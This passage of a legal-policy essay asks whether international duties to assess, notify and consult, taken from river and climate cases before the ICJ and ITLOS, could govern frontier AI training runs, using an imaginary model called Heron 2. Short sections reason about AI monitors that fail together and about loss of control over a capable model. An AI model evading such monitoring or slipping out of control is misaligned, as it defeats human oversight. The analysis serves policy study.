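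The Court also acknowledged that some forms of assessment may be poorly suited to climate change. A study of one power station will nearly always show that the station has no measurable effect on global temperature, so an official who reads only that study has no reason to ask for changes. But the Court pointed out that a project study can reveal practical ways to cut the station's emissions. A national study is unlikely to be detailed enough to identify them.

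Project studies are also more useful if they cover effects beyond the site. Foster reports that Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wanted decisions on producing fossil fuels to consider the emissions from burning them, since people produce these fuels to burn them. Developers likewise train models so that people will use them, which is a good reason for an assessment of training to cover the model's later use.

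Mayer's approach would suit AI fairly well, because a court could look for serious gaps in a government's overall conduct without calculating its exact contribution to a global risk. He quotes Judge Nolte, who denied that courts could derive fixed emissions limits from customary law alone. Setting a national limit on AI risk would be even harder, because that risk has no agreed unit.

### Do AI risks add up like emissions?

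A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever country it comes from. Engineers can measure or estimate the tonnes from each source, and a government can add them up.

AI risks are much harder to add together. Officials can total the compute that developers use, but compute is a weak proxy for danger. The harms also overlap, because a criminal who already has one good hacking model gains little from a second.

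Without further safeguards, Heron 2, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, would cause about $60 million a year in added harm to foreign hospitals. Suppose three other developers plan to release equally capable models in the same month. If each assessor assumes that the other three developers will release their models, each will find that the model it is assessing adds almost no harm, even though the hospitals still lose an extra $60 million a year.

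Each of four power stations adds its emissions to the total whatever the others do, so this problem does not arise for them. For AI, someone has to compare a world with all four models to a world with none before looking at each run. The harm could then be split equally, at $15 million per developer, or in proportion to expected use. The assessment can start before this choice is made, because under paragraph 276 the difficulty of identifying shares does not remove the risk.

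Models can also reduce one another's harm. If hospitals use a new model to find and repair flaws in their software, an older hacking model becomes less dangerous. But two models may be more dangerous together, for instance if one is good at finding flaws and the other at tricking staff into revealing passwords.

The evidence is also weaker for AI than for climate change. The Court could support the claim that emissions together cause significant harm with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the states in the case accepted as the best available science. Governments have no comparable body of agreed findings about the combined risk from AI.

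The analogy with emissions is therefore a poor guide to calculating AI risk, but it works better as a legal argument. The Court required cumulative assessment because activities that each seem harmless alone can cause harm when they interact, and this reasoning holds even if their effects cannot be added up in tonnes. The main legal obstacle is still that the Court was discussing environmental harm. It also called the climate risk "distinct" because activities in every state contribute to it, whereas only a few states host frontier developers. That difference weakens the legal analogy but would make a joint assessment easier to organise.

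### Ten runs with a 1 per cent risk

Suppose developers carry out ten training runs and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the runs are independent, so that a failure in one makes failure in another no more likely, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Ten separate assessments would each report a risk of 1 per cent, and none would contain the higher figure.

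Real runs are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar training methods, learn from the same research and hire each other's staff, so a flaw in a common method could affect them all. The table compares three cases in which each run has a risk of about 1 per cent. A flaw that would make every run fail accounts for half of that risk in the second case and all of it in the third.

| Source of the risk | At least one disaster | Two or more disasters | Ten disasters |
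|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 9.6% | 0.4% | Practically zero |
| Half independent, half from a shared flaw | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Entirely from a shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The middle figure, 1 − 0.995¹¹ ≈ 5.4%, comes from treating the shared flaw as an eleventh way to fail, with the same 0.5 per cent probability as each of the ten independent ones.

The average number of disasters is about 0.1 in all three cases. Sharing a method makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but if something does, more runs fail at once. If a single disaster would be irreversible, as with loss of control over a very capable model, a government should care most about the first column of figures. For attacks on hospitals, ten failures in the same month could be much worse than ten spread over several years, because the affected countries would all need the same experts at once.

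The remedies also differ. Cancelling one of ten independent runs reduces the chance of any disaster from 9.6 to 8.6 per cent. If all the risk comes from a shared flaw, cancelling one run leaves the chance at 1 per cent, so the developers need to find and correct the flaw.

Shared safeguards have a similar effect. Suppose each run has a 10 per cent chance of producing a dangerous model, and a monitoring tool has a 10 per cent chance of failing to stop it. Each run's risk is again 1 per cent. If every developer buys the same tool, and the tool either works for all of them or for none, the chance of at least one disaster is:

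10% × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5%

This is lower than 9.6 per cent, but the chance of two or more disasters rises from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent. Sharing may still make sense if the common tool is better than the ones the developers would build separately. If that tool's chance of failure were 5 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster would fall to about 3.3 per cent.

Safeguards that fail together within a single run are more dangerous. An assessor might reason that a disaster requires two failures, one in the model's training to refuse harmful requests and one in a second model that monitors it, and multiply a 10 per cent chance of each to get a 1 per cent risk. But if the developer made the monitor from the same model, both may fail on the same requests, and the true risk could be as high as 10 per cent. Across ten independent runs with that higher risk, the chance of at least one disaster would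 be about 65 per cent. Someone who compared test results from many runs would be more likely to notice this mistake than an assessor who saw results from only one.

### What an assessment of one run leaves out

Developers in a race react to one another, but an assessor who studies one run usually treats other developers' behaviour as fixed. A developer that expects a rival's release may shorten its own tests, and the rival may then do the same. If this raised the risk of disaster in each of the ten independent runs from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from 9.6 to 14 per cent. Each assessor would see an increase of only half a percentage point, and might not know that the developer's haste had affected anyone else. These figures are invented, and the real effect of racing on safety is hard to measure because companies rarely admit to cutting tests short.

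Training methods also spread between developers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the details of its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, along with its weights and a description of how it had trained the model. Other developers could then copy the approach. A study of o1-preview's own abilities would have missed this spread, although competitors can learn which approach to pursue just from seeing that it works.

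Open models now tend to match proprietary ones within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the public release of each major open model's weights and that of the first proprietary model with an equal or better score. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December.

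Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that open models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its own index since January 2026. The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, matched the score the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. An assessor should prefer the figure for the relevant danger, because a model can catch up on general tests before it catches up on hacking. None of these figures measures the time since training ended, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

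The lag matters because a developer's safeguards protect people only while criminals have no good substitute. With the proposed safeguards, Heron 2 would add about $20 million of harm a year. Suppose that six months after its release, another company publishes a model that is as good at hacking as Heron 2 would have been without them. The added harm in the first year would then be:

($20 million × ½) + ($60 million × ½) = $40 million

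An assessment of Heron 2 alone would give only half this figure. The other company's assessment should cover the rest, but that company's government might not require one. The assessor of Heron 2 should therefore estimate how long the safeguards will remain useful.

### Assessing a whole programme

Governments can already study many projects together through strategic environmental assessment. The 2003 Kyiv Protocol to the Espoo Convention, in force since 2010, requires parties to assess certain official plans and programmes before adopting them, in fields such as energy, industry and transport. A government can then examine a whole road network while it can still choose railways instead. If a plan is likely to have significant effects in another party's territory, the government must notify that party before adopting the plan.

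The protocol does not oblige governments to assess AI training. It concerns effects on the environment and health, exempts plans that serve only national defence, and binds neither the United States nor China. But it is a better model for combined risk than a series of project assessments. It also fits one reading of the ICJ opinion, since Foster thinks the Court may have used "general procedures" to mean strategic assessments before wide-ranging decisions.

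For AI, a government could ask developers each year which frontier runs they plan. Its officials would look for methods, data and monitoring tools that several runs share, and estimate when comparable open models will appear. They could then compare policies that no developer could adopt alone, such as spacing out releases, requiring some safeguards to come from different suppliers, or delaying the publication of weights until hospitals have repaired known flaws. Each developer would use the government's forecast of other models in its own assessment, so none of the four developers in the example could still assume that the other three would cause the harm anyway.

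A programme assessment cannot replace the study of an individual run, because it would be too general to reveal, for instance, that Heron 2's practice tasks include hacking. The combination the Court described in paragraph 298 is more sensible, with a general procedure for all runs and a separate assessment for the most significant ones.

Private companies decide what to train, but most governments that host frontier developers have policies that could be assessed, because they subsidise data centres, regulate chips or set safety rules. In a country with no AI policy at all, one could fairly object that there is no official programme to assess. Foster's example of a general procedure is a national decision to reopen bidding for oil and gas exploration, which also lets private companies act. A government could similarly assess a decision to subsidise a group of data centres, or to leave training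 unregulated.

The assessment would also go out of date faster than one for a road network. ITLOS interpreted the law of the sea convention as requiring parties to keep the effects of activities they permit under continuing surveillance. A government could likewise monitor the effects of its AI programme and update the assessment whenever a major open model appeared or several developers adopted a new method.

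The hardest part is including runs in other countries. In paragraph 304, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to cooperate on climate change requires states to make good-faith efforts to reach appropriate forms of collective action, but does not oblige them to conclude treaties. By analogy, the few governments that host frontier developers could share the number of runs they expect, broad forecasts of dangerous abilities and the names of widely used safeguards, without revealing any model's design. If a rival refused, a government could still estimate the rival's plans from its data centres and recent releases, and give a range for the combined risk.

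## What happens if a state skips these steps?

Argentina proved that Uruguay had broken a procedural duty, and Nicaragua proved the same of Costa Rica. The Court declared both breaches, but it did not order either state to pay compensation, undo its project or guarantee that it would not repeat the breach. A state that let a developer train a model without an assessment could expect similar treatment, unless another state went to court early or could later prove serious harm.

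### What Argentina and Nicaragua received

Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the Botnia mill, pay for losses to tourism and farming, and guarantee that it would follow the river treaty in future. In paragraphs 267 to 282 of Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice refused all three requests. It held that declaring that Uruguay had breached the treaty was itself "satisfaction", a legal remedy for injuries that do not involve material loss. It also refused to order Uruguay to stop the breaches, because they were already over.

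Thirteen of the fourteen judges supported the finding that included the declaration. All fourteen, including the three who disagreed with the majority about pollution, rejected the remaining requests, among them the request to dismantle the mill.

Under customary law, a state that breaks a rule must restore the earlier situation, unless this is impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. Argentina pointed out that Uruguay had accepted the risk of having to dismantle the mill when it kept building. Uruguay replied that demolition would be wildly disproportionate to a procedural mistake. The Court did not need to weigh the burden against the benefit, because Uruguay could have followed every step correctly and still built the same mill. Uruguay had been free to build "at its own risk" once the talks failed, and Argentina had not proved that the mill broke the rules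 on pollution.

In 2015, the International Court of Justice also rejected Nicaragua's requests for further remedies (paragraphs 224 to 227). It refused restoration and compensation because these are remedies for material injury, which Nicaragua had not proved. It found no grounds for a cessation order because the missing assessment no longer affected Nicaragua's rights. It also refused to forbid future works without an assessment, since it had no reason to think that Costa Rica would ignore the judgment. The judges voted 13 to 3 to reject the two countries' remaining requests.

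Elsewhere in the same judgment, the Court held that Nicaragua had to compensate Costa Rica because it had caused proven material damage by digging channels on Costa Rican territory. In 2018 the Court set the amount at about $379,000.

### The case against separating procedure from harm

In *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010), two of the judges in Pulp Mills thought a declaration of breach was too little. They pointed out that the rules on sharing a river are very general and often conflict, so whether a state followed the procedure is one of the best signs of whether it respected the other state's rights. They argued that proper notice might have led Uruguay to choose a better site, and that without it Argentina faced what amounted to a fait accompli.

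In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*, Vinuesa (2010), whom Argentina had chosen as a judge, noted that Argentina could not take samples at the mill or on the Uruguayan side of the river. He thought Uruguay should have had to give the Court the information it had failed to give Argentina.

Vinuesa also questioned the presumption that Uruguay would behave better in future. Uruguay had broken the same duties over both mills, and its foreign minister had told the Senate in 2003 that accepting the joint commission's jurisdiction would mean giving up the government's powers. Even so, Vinuesa thought a separate guarantee was redundant, because the Court had already said that Uruguay must keep monitoring the mill and cooperate with the commission.

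The dissenters are right that a state can lose something important even if no pollution follows. Argentina lost a chance to influence the project, but it had no veto, so demolishing the mill would have given it more than it could have insisted on in proper talks. A better remedy would have been an order to reopen talks about safeguards, based on a full exchange of evidence. Such an order would suit AI well, because a developer can retrain or restrict a finished model much more easily than an engineer can move a mill.

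### What a court could order once the model exists

Suppose the government lets the developer train the imaginary model Heron 2 without an assessment, and one of the 40 countries with outdated hospital software then sues. No court has decided such a case, so the possible remedies come from the river cases and the climate opinion.

The country would first ask for cessation, an end to the wrongful conduct. According to Columbia Law School's *State Responsibility and the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), a state can breach its duties, and have to end the breach, even if no one proves damage. In the climate opinion, the Court said that cessation may require a state to revoke the laws or administrative measures that constitute the breach. If the government had issued a permit for Heron 2, a court could require it to withdraw the permit until someone had assessed the run. A government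 with no permit system would have to create the missing rules.

Once training ended, a state that had skipped these steps would argue that its breach had ended too, as the International Court of Justice held of Uruguay's breach in Pulp Mills. The other state's best reply is that wide internal use and release are still to come, and that the duty to assess lasts as long as the project.

Restitution would mean returning to a world without Heron 2. Deleting a model is technically easier than demolishing a mill, and regulators have required it under domestic law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. But deletion would destroy an expensive asset. If each chip costs $2 an hour, an invented but plausible price, the computing for Heron 2 would cost:

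100,000 chips × 87 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $420 million

Removing the hacking tasks and checking some customers' identities would avoid two-thirds of the $60 million in harm the model adds each year. If the developer had already trained the model on those tasks, it could repeat post-training from the earlier saved copy for much less than the cost of a new model. A court would probably find deletion disproportionate. It might decide differently if Heron 2 carried a real risk of causing an epidemic, since $420 million is small compared with the damage from an epidemic.

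The possible remedies shrink as the weights spread:

| Where the model is | What a court could require of the government | What it could no longer achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | A pause until the assessment is complete | Nothing important, if the pause comes early |
| Finished, on the developer's servers | An assessment before release, limits on access or, in an extreme case, deletion | An influence on the original training plan |
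| Copied by a thief | Warnings to other states and help in tracing the copies | Control over the stolen copies |
| Published | Removal from websites under its control, and technical help for exposed hospitals | Recall of the weights |

Deletion would also be incomplete if the developer had used Heron 2 to generate training data for other models, because some of its abilities could survive in those models. The developer's staff would still know how to build another model like it.

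If thousands of people have downloaded the model's weights, restitution is impossible and the injured country would have to rely on satisfaction or compensation. Compensation requires proof of damage, so the country could be left with only a declaration that the other state broke the law until someone used the model to cause harm, such as by attacking its hospitals.

A guarantee about future runs might be more useful than any order about Heron 2, because an AI developer may train several models a year, whereas Costa Rica was unlikely to build another border road every year. If a government had already skipped two assessments, a court would have better grounds to find the "special circumstances" that justify a guarantee.

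### Court orders before harm occurs

Pulp Mills took almost four years from application to judgment. A court can act much faster through provisional measures, binding orders that protect the parties' rights while a case continues. The applicant generally must show that the court probably has jurisdiction and that waiting could cause irreparable prejudice to its rights. Under the law of the sea convention, a risk of serious harm to the marine environment can satisfy the second requirement instead.

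In 2001 Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland argued that Britain had not properly assessed the risks and that starting the plant would be close to irreversible. Britain said it could still decommission the plant, although this would be difficult and expensive.

In the *MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001), ITLOS refused to suspend the plant's authorisation. It found no urgent need for suspension in the short time before a separate arbitral tribunal could take over the case, and it recorded a British promise that the plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material by sea until the following summer. But it ordered the two governments to consult immediately, exchange information about the risks, monitor them and work out measures to prevent pollution. It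 asked for a first report within two weeks.

Malaysia got more from the tribunal two years later, when it complained that Singapore's land reclamation was damaging the strait between them. ITLOS's *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003) required the two countries to set up a group of independent experts. The experts had up to a year to study the effects and propose remedies, but had to report sooner on the area that worried Malaysia most. The tribunal also told Singapore not to reclaim land in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment.

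The order was less of a defeat for Singapore than this suggests. In *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement*, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stressed that the tribunal had not stopped the work and that Singapore had already agreed to a joint study. Singapore had also promised in court to do nothing irreversible to a stone wall around the disputed area until the study was finished. But the order gave Malaysia a binding commitment with a deadline, and the two governments settled the dispute in April 2005.

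The tribunal issued its order against Britain 24 days after Ireland's request, and its order against Singapore 33 days after Malaysia's. Training Heron 2 would take 87 days, so a court that moved as quickly could order a joint study during the run, with outside experts testing each saved copy of the model. The applicant's argument would be strongest just before the developer published the weights. The applicant would find it harder to show irreparable prejudice from training that took place entirely on secure servers.

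Requesting an interim order does not always stop the work. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice refused Argentina's request in July 2006, ten weeks after it was made, and the mill went ahead. In the San Juan dispute, the Court made an order in 2011, but Nicaragua dug two more channels in the disputed area in 2013. The judges unanimously found that Nicaragua had broken the order.

### Which states can be taken to court?

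The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. A state can consent in advance by accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, which allows any other state that has done the same to sue it. Iceland became the 75th state to do so in February 2026, according to ASIL's *International Law in Brief* (2026). Most of the states where frontier developers work have not:

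| State | Accepts compulsory jurisdiction? | Examples of developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No. It ended its acceptance in 1986, after Nicaragua had sued it. | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| China | No | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI |
| France | No. It ended its acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests. | Mistral |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with exceptions | Google DeepMind, which has an American owner |

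The United Nations' public list of these declarations shows the American one as no longer in force. The Council of Europe (2017) found that 27 of its 47 members accepted compulsory jurisdiction, including Britain but not France.

Even Britain's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction does not guarantee that a case will be heard. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued the nuclear powers for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could proceed, because the others had not accepted jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed those three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. A state worried about a training run should therefore put its legal complaint to the other government in writing before it sues.

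Less than five months after that ruling, Britain changed its terms for accepting the court's jurisdiction. Its new declaration, published by the ICJ as *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other recognised nuclear powers also take part. Britain kept the right to add exceptions with immediate effect, so it could exclude disputes about AI in the same way.

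It also requires six months' written notice of a claim. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) criticises Canada for combining a similar notice period with a right to change its terms at once, because a government that is warned of a case can then change its terms to block it. The delay alone would be a serious problem for AI. If a state gave notice on the day Heron 2's training began, it could not file the case or ask for an interim order until about three months after the run had ended.

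A treaty can also give a court jurisdiction. Argentina relied on the river treaty, Nicaragua and Costa Rica on a regional agreement, and Ireland and Malaysia on the law of the sea convention. No comparable treaty covers AI training. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI leaves its parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

Winning a case would not guarantee compliance. The UN Security Council can enforce the Court's judgments, but all four states in the table are permanent members and could veto enforcement. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it.

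### Advisory opinions and claims by other states

The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without any particular state's consent. It could ask the Court whether the duties to assess, notify and consult cover serious harm that is not environmental. The answer would be more useful than a ruling on a single training run, because most of the legal uncertainty about AI depends on it. But the climate opinion took more than two years, and a new opinion would not be binding. The judges might also confine the duties to the environment, which would weaken the argument for applying them to AI by analogy.

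An advisory opinion could also clarify who may complain. A country entitled to notice of Heron 2 could claim that it was itself injured. If states owe the duty to all other states, as they do the duty to protect the climate, a country at no particular risk could also make a claim. It could ask for the breach to stop and for reparation to the victims, but not for compensation for itself. This would let a country with experienced lawyers act for others that could not afford a case. The problem of jurisdiction would remain, since a right to complain does not oblige the other state to appear in court.

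### Countermeasures and their limits

A state that cannot sue may be able to take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally breach an obligation to another state but are permitted as a temporary response to that state's own breach. One of the 40 countries could bar Heron 2 from its market even if a trade agreement required it to admit foreign software. If no agreement prevented this, it could simply ban the model under its own law.

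The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its Prevention Articles, set strict conditions on countermeasures. The injured state must first ask the other state to comply and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Their aim must be to make the other state comply, so they must end once it does.

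Proportionality would rule out a severe response to a missing assessment that had not yet led to any harm. A state that takes countermeasures also does so at its own risk. If a court later decided that the duty to assess did not cover AI, a state that had closed its market in response would have broken the law. The Commission left open whether states that were not injured themselves may take countermeasures, so a group of worried governments could not safely assume that they all had this right.

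In practice, small countries have little leverage over a state that skips these steps. The United States or the European Union could put real pressure on a developer's government by restricting access to their markets, but a country with a few thousand customers could not.

### What a treaty could add

Governments could avoid many of these difficulties by agreeing on specific rules. One example of how far they could go is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence. The draft acknowledges that it was not written by experts in international law.

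The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Governments would have to report runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international agency before the runs began. The agency would have 30 days to object, could extend that period, and could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities during training.

| | Customary law, if it covers AI | The 1975 river treaty | The draft AI treaty |
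|---|---|---|---|
| Who screens the project | The state of origin | A joint commission | An international agency |
| Standstill | Only for steps that would make talks pointless | Until the period for talks ends | At least 30 days for reported runs, unless the agency approves sooner |
| Outside checks | Only with the state's consent | Monitoring through the joint commission | Inspectors admitted within 24 hours |
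| If a state does not comply | A declaration if a court has jurisdiction, or countermeasures | Either country can go to the Court | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions and, in the last resort, force |

Inspection would be the greatest improvement on customary law, because other states could check what a government told them. Under the draft, a majority of a 15-member council could send inspectors to a suspected site. The permanent members of the Security Council would have five of the seats but no veto.

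Overall, the draft is closer to a prohibition than to a duty to assess. Heron 2 would be 300 times over the limit, so it would be banned and there would be nothing to consult about. Governments that want to continue frontier training could adopt the waiting period and the inspections without the ban, and add a clause giving the Court jurisdiction. That would be closer to the river treaty, which Argentina and Uruguay have accepted for half a century.

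The draft is legally weakest where it permits states to sabotage or attack AI facilities, including those of states outside the treaty. That permission rests on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the right applies when an armed attack occurs, and training a model is hard to describe as one. A treaty also cannot remove the Charter's protection from states that never joined the treaty.

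Any treaty would bind only its parties, and the governments with the most advanced developers would give up the most freedom by joining. Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" may be easier to agree on because it is less demanding, but since it would be voluntary, it would give nobody a right to sue.

### The missing assessment as evidence

A breach that leads only to a declaration that the state broke the law today may matter much more if harm follows. If criminals used Heron 2 to shut down a foreign hospital, the hospital's state could cite the lack of any assessment as strong evidence that the state of origin had failed to take proper care.

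Proving that the failure caused the damage would be harder. With existing models, 20 of the 200 serious attacks each year succeed. With Heron 2 and no further safeguards, 26 succeed. The share of successful attacks that the model accounts for is therefore:

(26 − 20) ÷ 26 ≈ 23%

A government that knew only that criminals had attacked one of its hospitals could not show that Heron 2 was probably responsible. It would need records, which the developer might hold, of how the attackers had used the model. It would also have to show that an assessment would have led to safeguards that could have prevented the attack.

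The International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between a breach and the damage, but its climate opinion described this standard as flexible. In 2022 the court also accepted rough overall sums when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for wartime harm, because the evidence did not establish each loss. Uganda had occupied part of Congolese territory and committed far more serious breaches, so the case is only a distant precedent for a claim about six extra hospital attacks a year.

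Vinuesa's argument would be especially useful here. A state that had withheld its assessment, or never made one, should have to produce the test results and usage records that the injured state lacked. Judges would then need help understanding this evidence. In Pulp Mills, Al-Khasawneh and Simma criticised the Court for trying to resolve the science without appointing its own experts. The Court had appointed experts in the Corfu Channel case to find out what Albania could have seen from its coast. A court could similarly ask independent specialists whether a competent assessor would have foreseen what Heron 2 could do.

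The possibility of being sued after harm occurs gives a government some reason to carry out an assessment, even if nobody can sue it today for skipping one. This incentive is strongest for damage that investigators can trace and the state can afford to repair. It is weakest for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over an AI system, because a judgment might come too late to help anyone.
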